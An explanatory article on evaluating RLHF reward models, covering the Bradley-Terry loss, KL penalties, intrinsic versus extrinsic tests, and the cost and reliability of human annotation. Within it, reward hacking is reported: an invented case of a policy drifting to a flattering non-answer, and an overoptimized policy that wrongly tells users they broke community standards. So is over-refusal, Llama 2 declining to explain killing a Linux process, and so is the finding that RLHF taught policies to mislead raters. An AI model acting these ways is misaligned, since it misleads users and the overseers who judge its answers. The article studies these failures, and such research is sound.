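# Evaluating reward models directly: intrinsic metrics, and the reliance of RLHF studies on human annotation

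## What is a reward model, and what are the two ways of evaluating one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer to it and returns a number, higher for a better answer. Developers train it on human judgments about which of two answers is better. It then rates answers in place of the human judges while the developers train a chatbot, because that training produces far more answers than people could rate. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

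Errors in a reward model's scores carry over into the chatbot trained with it, so developers need to know how good the reward model is. They can examine the scores directly, or train a chatbot with the reward model and judge the chatbot. In 2023, Shen and co-authors argued that the field had no proper method for testing the scores directly, which left researchers dependent on judging the chatbot.

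### RLHF in three steps

The procedure took its familiar form at OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by contractors, and then used the human comparisons.

The first step is to collect preference pairs. Suppose someone asks a language model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and the model produces two answers. In answer A, the reason is that air scatters blue light. In answer B, it is that the sky reflects the sea. A person reads both and marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the mark make up one preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking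 of nine contains 36, so they could quickly collect many comparisons from 33,000 prompts.

Step two is to train the reward model on those pairs. The usual starting point is another language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts this model until the answers people chose tend to get the higher numbers. Say that it ends up giving A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5. (There are other designs. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, also describe generative reward models, which use a language model's ability to write text and deliver the verdict in words.)

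Step three is to optimize the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the language model being trained. The policy generates answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After enough rounds, the policy should attribute the sky's color to scattering more often and to the sea less often. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. The policy's only information about what people want now comes from the reward model and whatever it learned earlier.

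### From two rewards to one probability

Step two needs a rule that connects a pair of scores to a human choice. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models, write it in this form, where r(A) is the reward for answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r(A)) gives an equivalent version that is easier to reason about:

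P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This formula applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to the difference between the two rewards. In the sky example, the difference is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probability that a person would choose A is about 0.82. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so if nine people in ten would choose A, the best-fitting difference is log 9, or about 2.2.

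The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Each pair corrects the gap between the two scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Choosing A therefore widens the gap with a strength of 0.18, and choosing B narrows it with a strength of 0.82. The gap settles where the two kinds of correction balance.

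### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. If we add 5 to every reward for the sky prompt, A goes from 2.0 to 7.0 and B from 0.5 to 5.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability is still 0.82 and the loss is still 0.20. Comparisons involving any other answer to that prompt don't change either. We could also add a different number to the rewards for each of the other prompts without changing the loss.

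If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits the preference data equally well for any function c. No number of preference pairs can determine this prompt-dependent shift, because both answers in a pair always belong to the same prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) discusses the general problem, partial identifiability, in which two different reward functions imply the same human feedback.

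Changing the scale of the rewards, however, does change the loss. Doubling both rewards widens the gap from 1.5 to 3.0 and raises the probability to 0.95. The preference data therefore contain information about the reward gaps between answers to the same prompt, but not about the overall level of those rewards.

Ouyang and colleagues knew that their loss is unaffected by shifts in reward, so before step three they added one constant to all the rewards, chosen so that the contractors' written answers scored zero on average. This sets the overall level but doesn't remove an offset of 5 that applies only to the sky prompt.

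Raw scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. Suppose an answer about the sky gets 7.0 and a cover letter gets 3.0. The sky answer may be better, or its prompt may simply have a larger offset, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. This problem affects metrics that pool raw scores across prompts without first removing the offset, but not metrics that compare answers to the same prompt.

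### PPO, DPO, best-of-N and the KL penalty

Developers can put the rewards to use in several ways, and the choice matters for how one evaluates the reward model later.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) in step three. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO slightly adjusts the policy's weights to make answers that scored better than expected more probable. "Proximal" refers to the limit on how much a single update can change the policy. Because the policy keeps changing, the reward model has to score answers that no one had seen when the preference pairs were collected.

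The KL penalty is a brake on this process. A high score is only trustworthy for answers somewhat like those in the preference data, and a policy that drifts far away may find answers that score well and are bad. This is overoptimization. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalized reward = r(x, y) − β · log(probability of y under the policy / probability of y under the starting model)

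With an illustrative β of 0.1, if the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write answer A, the logarithm is about 3.0 and the reward drops from 2.0 to 1.7. If it has become 20,000 times as likely, the reward drops to about 1.0. The name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is the average of this logarithm over the policy's answers.

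A prompt-dependent shift does not change which policy is best under this formula, because every answer to the prompt gains the same 5 points. The shift can still affect the algorithm that searches for that policy. Kaufmann and colleagues describe P3O, an alternative to PPO that is provably unaffected by replacing a reward function with an equivalent one, and they note that PPO lacks this property.

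Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the probabilities that the policy assigns to answers as an implicit reward. In the example, DPO would raise the probability of A relative to B without computing the scores 2.0 and 0.5. Zhong and colleagues add that implicit rewards generally do worse than explicit reward models at reward modelling. Developers sometimes still use an explicit reward model to pick the pairs for DPO.

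In best-of-N, which involves no training, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With N = 4 and scores of 0.5, 2.0, 1.1 and −0.4, the user gets the answer that scored 2.0. Adding 5 to all four scores would not change which answer the user gets.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Kaufmann and colleagues write that one benefit of splitting RLHF into reward learning and policy training is that the reward model can be evaluated in isolation. This is called intrinsic evaluation, and it means examining the model's scores on a fixed set of prompts and answers, without training a policy. Extrinsic evaluation, or downstream evaluation, means judging the reward model by the behaviour of a policy trained or selected with it.

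Both terms come from natural language processing. Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993), in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, developed a general framework for testing such systems, and they published a book on the subject in 1996. A workshop summary of a talk by Karen Sparck Jones, *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, reproduces the book's definitions. Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's own objective, and extrinsic criteria relate to its function in the setting where people use it. For a translation program, translation quality is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can tidy up the text is an extrinsic one.

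A reward model is a component of a larger process. In *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, Resnik and Lin (2010) describe the extrinsic test of a component as running the whole system with and without it, or with a substitute in its place. A researcher can apply this test to two reward models by training a policy with each and comparing the policies.

Whether an evaluation is intrinsic depends on what is being evaluated. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, Sparck Jones gives the example of a program that teaches architecture students. If the program and its students are evaluated together, she classes a measurement of how fast the students learn as intrinsic. The same reasoning applies to RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues' main metric was how often human raters preferred a policy's answers to those of a baseline, which is an intrinsic evaluation of the policy but an extrinsic evaluation of the reward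 model used to train it.

Researchers in the older field already knew that intrinsic and extrinsic tests can disagree. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, criticized speech-recognition research for assuming, without saying so, that better performance on the subtask brings better performance on the task. Her counterexample was searching through recordings. Once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method affects the results far more than further gains in transcription do. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, observes that academic labs often lack the resources for a proper extrinsic test and use intrinsic ones as an approximation, although many common ones may not correlate with the extrinsic result. Every intrinsic score for a reward model relies on the assumption Sparck Jones criticized, so that assumption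 needs checking for reward models too.

(Reinforcement learning has an unrelated use of the word. An "intrinsic reward" or "intrinsic motivation" is a bonus that encourages an agent to explore, for instance to visit situations where the reward model is uncertain. It has nothing to do with intrinsic evaluation.)

### Three properties that people run together

A reward model can be tested without training a policy, without human labels, or without samples from the policy the developer cares about, and any of these can be true without the others. "Intrinsic" is often used as if it meant inexpensive, automatic and free of human labels, but those are separate properties.

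An intrinsic test can still depend on human annotation. For example, a developer can keep a set of human preference pairs out of training and check how often the reward model gives the higher score to the preferred answer (its ranking accuracy). This test is intrinsic because it trains no policy, but people still have to label the pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an extrinsic test that needs no human raters, the rollout method, which trains a policy on the learned reward and then scores the policy's behaviour with the known ground-truth reward. Researchers have a ground-truth reward in a simulated task, but never for human preferences.

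People most easily overlook whether a metric needs samples from a policy. For example, measuring how widely a reward model's scores spread over one policy's answers requires no training or labels, but the result can differ between policies even when the reward model stays the same.

| Test of a reward model | Trains a policy? | Needs human labels? | Needs samples from the policy? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
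| Ranking accuracy on existing human preference pairs | No | Yes | No | Intrinsic |
| Spread of scores over one policy's answers | No | No | Yes | Intrinsic |
| Rollout method with a known ground-truth reward | Yes | No | Yes | Extrinsic |
| Human ratings of a policy trained with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extrinsic |
| Human ratings of answers picked by best-of-N | No | Yes | Yes | Extrinsic |

Best-of-N is an extrinsic test, although it can look intrinsic because it involves no training and takes much less compute than a PPO run. It uses the reward model to select from the policy's answers instead of to train the policy. Evaluators then judge the selected answer, which depends on the policy's abilities as well as on the reward model's scores. If all four answers about the sky attribute its color to the sea, even the best reward model will pick a wrong one.

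The label can also make an intrinsic benchmark sound extrinsic. Malik and colleagues describe RewardBench 2's format as "best-of-4". For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The benchmark is intrinsic because it tests no policy, and its answers are fixed in advance, with some written by people and the rest generated by 20 different models. To test how well its scores predict performance in use, Malik and colleagues ran actual best-of-N sampling and PPO training as separate experiments.

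## Why are reward models judged by the models trained on them, and what does that hide?

The best reason for extrinsic evaluation is that a reward model exists to train a policy, so the quality of the policy is the final test. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a good policy often doesn't need a perfectly accurate reward model. Misordering answers that the policy never writes does no harm, but a test on a fixed set of answers would still count it as an error.

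A fixed set can also miss mistakes that do matter, because training changes what the policy writes. In *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes a supervised alternative to the usual reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the KL penalty at zero answered a question about how ice cream machines work by saying that the user had violated community standards. It gave much the same reply to nearly every question meant to provoke bad behaviour, and to some harmless ones. This is overoptimization. Preference pairs collected before training would be unlikely to include such a reply to a question about ice cream.

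Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that the quality of the reward model sets the upper bound for the policy. Because this is only an upper bound, a weak policy may come from a bad reward model or from training that fell short of what a good one allowed.

### The argument of Shen and co-authors

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tried to explain why researchers know so little about which kinds of reward modelling help RLHF. Their partial explanation has four steps:

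1. The field lacks a proper intrinsic metric for reward models.
2. Researchers therefore rely heavily on the results of RLHF.
3. Judging those results often takes human annotation, which can be costly and unreliable.
4. Such evaluations therefore offer little guidance on how to improve reward modelling.

Only step 1 is supported by an experiment. The standard intrinsic metric is ranking accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Shen and colleagues also measured consistency, defined here as a reward model's ability to match similar-looking prompts to the right answers. Extra training raised one consistency score from 53.6% to 64.2% (chance is 50%), but raised accuracy only from 75.6% to 76.6%. Accuracy can therefore barely change while another property of the reward model changes a lot. This doesn't establish that the missing property matters for RLHF, or that no other intrinsic metric would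 capture it.

To find out whether consistency matters, Shen and colleagues trained two policies on StackExchange questions, one with a standard reward model and one with a more consistent one. Human raters then judged the answers to 500 questions. The policy trained with the more consistent reward model scored 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for the other, while relevance and factuality barely differed. They therefore validated their intrinsic metric with the kind of evaluation they were criticizing. It's hard to see how else they could have done it, but one pair of policies is thin evidence. Their account of the experiment is also inconsistent, because the main text describes a reward model fine-tuned on examples in the format of the consistency test, while the appendix describes one trained with a data-augmentation technique. The discrepancy matters because those two reward models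 had consistency scores of 60.9% and 53.1% on StackExchange.

They assert step 2 without surveying the field. For step 3 they cite two papers that used human annotation, but give no figures for its cost or reliability. The word "often" in that step matters, because an extrinsic evaluation doesn't have to involve people. Shen and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade their two policies on a set of test conversations.

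Step 4 is also an assertion, and it puts too much of the blame on annotation. Even if human ratings were free and perfectly reliable, we could tell which of two policies is better, but not whether the reward model or the training procedure made the difference.

### The optimizer is part of the test

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make that objection in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They conclude that direct evaluation of the reward model is impossible in most uses of RLHF because nobody knows the true reward function. Held-out accuracy is direct only in a weaker sense, since it compares the reward model with people's labels and not with the true reward. Researchers therefore usually fall back on extrinsic evaluation. The result then depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of compute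 and many smaller settings. Casper and colleagues call this process "inherently expensive and noisy", and say that it isn't clear which of these choices matter most.

Their other objection would apply even with a perfect optimizer. Human approval is both the training signal and the test, so failures in the two are correlated. Suppose annotators tend to prefer confident answers, including wrong ones. The reward model learns to score confidence highly, the policy learns to sound confident, and raters with the same weakness approve of the result. Exposing the problem requires a check that doesn't depend on approval, such as math problems with known solutions. Hiring more raters of the same kind won't expose it, and neither will an intrinsic test that uses their labels.

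Casper and colleagues class the evaluation of reward models as a "tractable" problem, meaning that better methods could reasonably address it without abandoning RLHF.

### Objective mismatch

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra describe a broader version of the problem, which they call objective mismatch. The term comes from a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions. More accurate predictions don't always earn the agent more reward. In RLHF, any of three things can improve without the others: the reward model's agreement with preference labels, the reward that the policy earns, and the finished chatbot's evaluation results. The mismatch arises when developers assume that progress on one carries over to the others. According to Lambert and Calandra, engineers commonly treat a rising reward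 as a sign that the policy is improving, and use extra compute to look for "stable" runs in which it keeps rising. A reward model can look good in this process because it is easy to optimize, even if its scores correlate poorly with the chatbot's quality. As an example of the mismatch, they cite the Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (that is, how to stop a program).

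They also criticize the last part, the evaluation. The most popular method for chatbots is to count how often their answers beat those of other leading models on a set of prompts. Developers can choose prompts that suit their own model, which even careful raters can't correct for, and they often don't publish the prompts.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper, so it describes these gaps without measuring them. It recommends studying one link at a time and holding the rest fixed, for example by using the same evaluation for every reward model being compared. This is sensible, but the next example shows that holding the settings fixed isn't enough.

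### An invented example: two reward models and two KL penalties

In this invented example, a policy can answer the question "Why is the sky blue?" in three ways. Before training, it gives the correct answer (scattering) 50% of the time, a wrong answer (the sea) 49% of the time, and a long, flattering essay that never answers the question 1% of the time. One reward model, "Steep", scores the correct answer far above the wrong one but overrates the essay. The other, "Gentle", scores the correct answer only slightly above the wrong one but doesn't overrate the essay.

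| Answer | Share before training | Reward from Steep | Reward from Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering (correct) | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| The sea (wrong) | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering essay (useless) | 1% | 3 | 0 |

For a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β, there is a formula for the policy that ideal training would reach:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

With β = 1, Steep multiplies the weight of the correct answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the weight of the essay by exp(3), or about 20. The essay started at 1%, so it stays rare. With β = 0.2, the two factors are exp(10), about 22,000, and exp(15), about 3.3 million, and the essay takes over. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%, the policies give the correct answer this often:

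| KL penalty | Trained with Steep | Trained with Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 84% | 73% |
| β = 0.2 | 25% | 99% |

A research group that trains with β = 1 would report that Steep is the better reward model, and a group that trains with β = 0.2 would report the opposite. Both would be right about their own setup, but wrong to present the result as a fact about the reward models alone.

Comparing two reward models at the same β is also unfair. The formula depends on r and β only through their ratio, r / β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. If two reward models score on different scales, the same β therefore leads to different amounts of optimization. The alternative is to tune β separately for each reward model, which takes many more training runs.

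### How much do real results vary?

*SuperHF* reports ten RLHF runs that differ only in the KL penalty. The average reward was −2.86 with no penalty, peaked at −1.85 with a penalty of 0.2, and fell to −2.13 at 0.4. *SuperHF* attributes the low rewards at small penalties to unstable training. These are rewards, not human ratings, but they show how much one training setting can change the result.

The penalty can also change how well an intrinsic metric appears to predict the results of training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured the correlation between reward models' accuracy and the results of PPO. A moderate penalty strengthened the overall correlation compared with no penalty, but made it less likely that the best-scoring reward model produced the best policy. A larger penalty weakened the correlation, and with a penalty of 0.5, training could collapse.

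*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides some evidence on the other side. It used a "gold" reward model to stand in for true human preferences in a simulation, and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier, although the paper warns that this finding may be sensitive to other settings. If it holds, researchers could plot quality against distance for each reward model and compare the curves instead of single end points. The ranking could still reverse wherever two curves cross.

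A published case comes close to the invented reversal, except that the method changes instead of the penalty. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) built four reward models, in two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters) and with two training sets. They used each one for both best-of-N and PPO, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward model | Best-of-N, average score | PPO, average score | PPO, win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
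|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback data | 56.9 | 62.2 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixed data | 58.3 | 61.6 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback data | 61.1 | 62.8 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixed data | 60.6 | 61.8 | 31.6 |

Of the two smaller reward models, the one trained on mixed data scores 1.4 points higher under best-of-N but 0.6 points lower under PPO. I would not put much weight on this reversal, since 0.6 points is a small gap and the two averages don't seem to cover the same tests. The best-of-N gains that Ivison and colleagues list imply a starting score of about 51, but the same starting policy gets 56.8 on their full set of benchmarks.

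Which reward model looks better also depends on the test. Of the two larger reward models, the one trained on mixed data produced the policy with the lower overall average, but that policy scored 4.9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. The four reward models' averages spanned 4.2 points with best-of-N but only 1.2 with PPO, and switching from DPO to PPO on the same preference data raised the average by 0.7 points. Because the last two effects are so close in size, a study that changes both the reward model and the training method can't show which one helped.

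The evidence on random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run, is less direct. Casper and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning results are often highly sensitive to initialization and hard to reproduce, but the studies they cite are from 2018, before RLHF chatbots. Zheng and colleagues describe PPO for language models as unstable and sensitive to its settings, and mention earlier work in which small code details accounted for much of PPO's apparent advantage.

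Comparing two reward models thoroughly would be expensive. Testing each with the ten penalties from *SuperHF* and three seeds per penalty would take 60 training runs. With 500 questions per policy, as in the study by Shen and colleagues, raters would have to judge 30,000 answers.

### The case for using both

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend evaluating reward models both with intrinsic tests and by training policies on them. Intrinsic tests are quick enough to repeat after every change to the reward model, and training a policy shows whether the change was worth making. They also cite McKinney and co-authors, who found that a reward model trained alongside one policy may fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. A single good policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will work elsewhere.

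The combination is most useful when the two results disagree. If a reward model does well on intrinsic tests but the policy is bad, developers can retrain the policy with other settings, then read its highest-scoring answers for something like the ice cream reply. If the reward model does badly but the policy is good, the reward model's errors may be on answers the policy never gives. Or a strong KL penalty may have kept the policy so close to the starting model that the reward model hardly mattered, which developers can check by comparing the policy with the starting model.

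## How much does human annotation cost, and how far can it be trusted?

Shen and co-authors' argument lacks figures on cost and reliability, but other researchers have published them. The cost of extrinsic evaluation includes ratings of a finished policy, but not the labels used to train a reward model. The labels cost much more, but developers can reuse them, whereas they have to buy new ratings for every new policy.

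### Labels for training a reward model

The early papers report how much work annotation took, but not what it cost. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. This took "thousands of labeler hours", which is almost two minutes per comparison even if the total was only 2,000 hours. The researchers also spent a lot of their own time training the labelers, answering questions in a chat room and holding video calls about disagreements.

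In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so each comparison took about 2.3 minutes, including its share of the reading time.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons. At 2.3 minutes each, labeling them would have taken about 54,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 27 people. Ouyang and colleagues kept costs down by having only one contractor label most comparisons.

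Nvidia, by contrast, used more annotators for each new HelpSteer dataset. *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200, with one per answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000, with an average of 3.41 per sample, and discarded about half of all the annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 for 40,476 samples, with three to five per sample. Its annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

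Prices per comparison are available from two recent papers:

- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per preference pair, with each pair taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. That makes roughly 80,000 to 120,000 annotations, for somewhere between $8,000 and $82,000.
- *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 for labor alone. This figure is the cost of one earlier annotation project divided by its number of samples, so it's a rough guide and not a market price. Synthetic pairs, which language models wrote and labelled, cost one to two cents each.

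Expert labels should cost much more. For example, a programmer who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on a comparison costs $10 per judgment, or $30 to $50 per pair if three to five programmers judge each one. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists despite having the strongest language models, so these companies presumably think the labels are worth the money.

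### Ratings of a finished policy

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of answers for quality and £0.60 to check a pair for errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than 90 seconds scoring a pair for quality.

Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2 used about 4,000 prompts with three raters each, or about 12,000 judgments per pair of models. That is less than 1% of the number of comparisons Meta collected for training, and even at $1.55 per judgment, it would cost less than $19,000. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a later benchmark for reward models, collected a similar number of votes (12,190).

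A company can afford one such evaluation, but a team that wants to test ten versions of a reward model needs ten, and $190,000 is a lot for a university lab. Even Meta first compared candidate policies by the scores from its latest reward models, "to save costs and increase iteration speed", and kept human evaluation for major versions. Cost therefore did affect its methods, as Shen and co-authors would expect. Selecting policies by reward can't reveal overoptimization, so Meta compared the rewards with ratings from three annotators and found the rewards well calibrated overall. It used a second, more general reward model as a further check.

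Extrinsic evaluation would be expensive even if the ratings were free, because it also requires training a policy. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their larger policy with reinforcement learning. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $15,000, close to the price of the human evaluation above.

### How often do raters agree?

Annotator agreement is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. Low agreement suggests that the labels are unreliable, since two raters who disagree about which answer is better can't both be right unless they want different things. In an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their hired labelers often disagreed. Later projects trained and supervised their labelers more closely.

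| Study | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, positive sentiment | Author and labeler, best of four | 44% |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Reddit summaries | Author and labeler, best of four | 38% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers, after discussion | about 95% |
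| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training labelers | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two held-out labelers | 77.3% |

The 2019 figures look worse than they are because the labelers chose from four answers. Two people picking at random agree only 25% of the time with four answers, compared with 50% with two. In the last two rows, the held-out labelers agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did, even though Ouyang and colleagues had screened only the training labelers, partly for agreement with the researchers. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement for its annotators, above the 60% to 75% it cites for comparison.

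Agreement varies a lot around these averages. Stiennon and colleagues found about 85% agreement for their best labelers on the easiest comparisons, but only about 65% for their weakest labelers on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same policy. Meta's raters also agreed less when the two models had similar win rates. This makes it harder to compare reward models using human annotation, because two policies trained with slightly different reward models will often write similar answers.

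Choosing easier comparisons would raise agreement but might not produce a better reward model. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that comparisons chosen for high agreement may teach the model only superficial differences.

The HelpSteer papers report a different statistic, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighted version they use counts large disagreements more heavily. For helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, weighted kappa was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after clearer guidelines and stricter quality control, and 0.791 after a final round of filtering. HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.890.

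These later figures are hard to interpret because both projects kept only the three annotations that agreed most with each other and dropped samples on which even those were far apart. If five people flipped coins to choose between two answers, at least three would always agree, so keeping those three would show perfect agreement even though the choices were random. The HelpSteer scales have more than two options, so the selection inflates agreement less, but it still inflates it.

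Filtering may still be good for training. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on the RewardBench test set, while one built from the same base model with the older HelpSteer data scored 66.1%. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the gap can't be attributed to filtering alone. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Filtering is riskier in an evaluation, because dropping contested comparisons means measuring only which policy people prefer when they agree.

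### What do raters get wrong?

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Hosking and colleagues tested this by varying the tone of answers from five language models. They instructed the models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable, and also collected answers without either instruction. Crowdworkers checked the answers for several types of error and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of 300 answers per error type themselves.

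| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

(The figures leave out answers in which the model refused to respond.)

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. The authors weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis, and each of their percentages rests on only about 60 answers because there were also versions with simple and complex language. The small differences in the last column could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that.

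Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark errors in 900 answers and another to score their overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also struggled to judge one aspect of an answer at a time. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different question, raters correctly marked it as irrelevant but also tended to mark it as factually wrong.

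Length also influences raters. The summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' policies tended to be longer than the human-written ones. Controlling for length reduced raters' preference for the policies' summaries by about 5 percentage points, though raters still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

Untrained raters may notice little in fluent text. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people to tell whether a story, news article or recipe came from a person or from GPT-3 (*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*). Without training, they did no better than guessing, and brief training raised their accuracy to 55% at most. Recognizing the author is a different task from judging quality, so this is only indirect evidence about preference ratings.

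These weaknesses matter more once a policy has trained on them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a policy's answers to reading comprehension and programming tasks were correct, and checked their judgments against reference answers. RLHF made the policies more convincing but no more accurate. Raters' false positive rate, how often they accepted a wrong answer, rose by 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. An extrinsic evaluation with these raters would have counted the training as a success, which is the correlated failure that Casper and colleagues warned about.

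Some raters may be using language models to do their rating. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had crowdworkers summarize research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. The share among raters could be lower, because a language model saves less effort on stating a preference than on writing a summary. Wang and colleagues prohibited annotators from using language models for HelpSteer3-Preference but let them search the internet.

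Open voting avoids paying raters. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. By January 2024, it had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users. Most criticism has been about how companies use the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants before releasing Llama 4, and that providers could choose which scores to publish. If all 27 were equally good, the highest-scoring one would be expected to score about two standard errors above its true level, so publishing only that score would exaggerate the model's quality even if every voter were careful and honest. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which can help a company train its models to suit the site's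 voters.

### How many comparisons does a small difference take?

Suppose that people prefer the answers of a new policy to those of an old one 53% of the time. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this, and accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when the true rate is 50%. The standard formula for the number of comparisons is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) / 0.03]² ≈ 2,180

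The 0.03 is the gap between 53% and 50%. Because the formula squares it, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Rater errors shrink the gap. If each rater picks the wrong answer with probability e, independently of the other raters and regardless of which policy is better, the observed win rate is:

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × 0.03

Nobody can observe e directly, but we can work it out from the agreement rate A. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

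A = (1 − e)² + e², which gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

The gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², which equals 1 / (2A − 1). With A = 0.73, each rater is wrong about 16% of the time, the observed win rate is 52%, and the researchers need 2,180 / 0.46, or about 4,700, comparisons.

| Agreement between raters | Error rate of each rater | Comparisons needed |
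|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2,180 |
| 95% | 3% | 2,420 |
| 80% | 11% | 3,630 |
| 73% | 16% | 4,730 |
| 65% | 23% | 7,260 |

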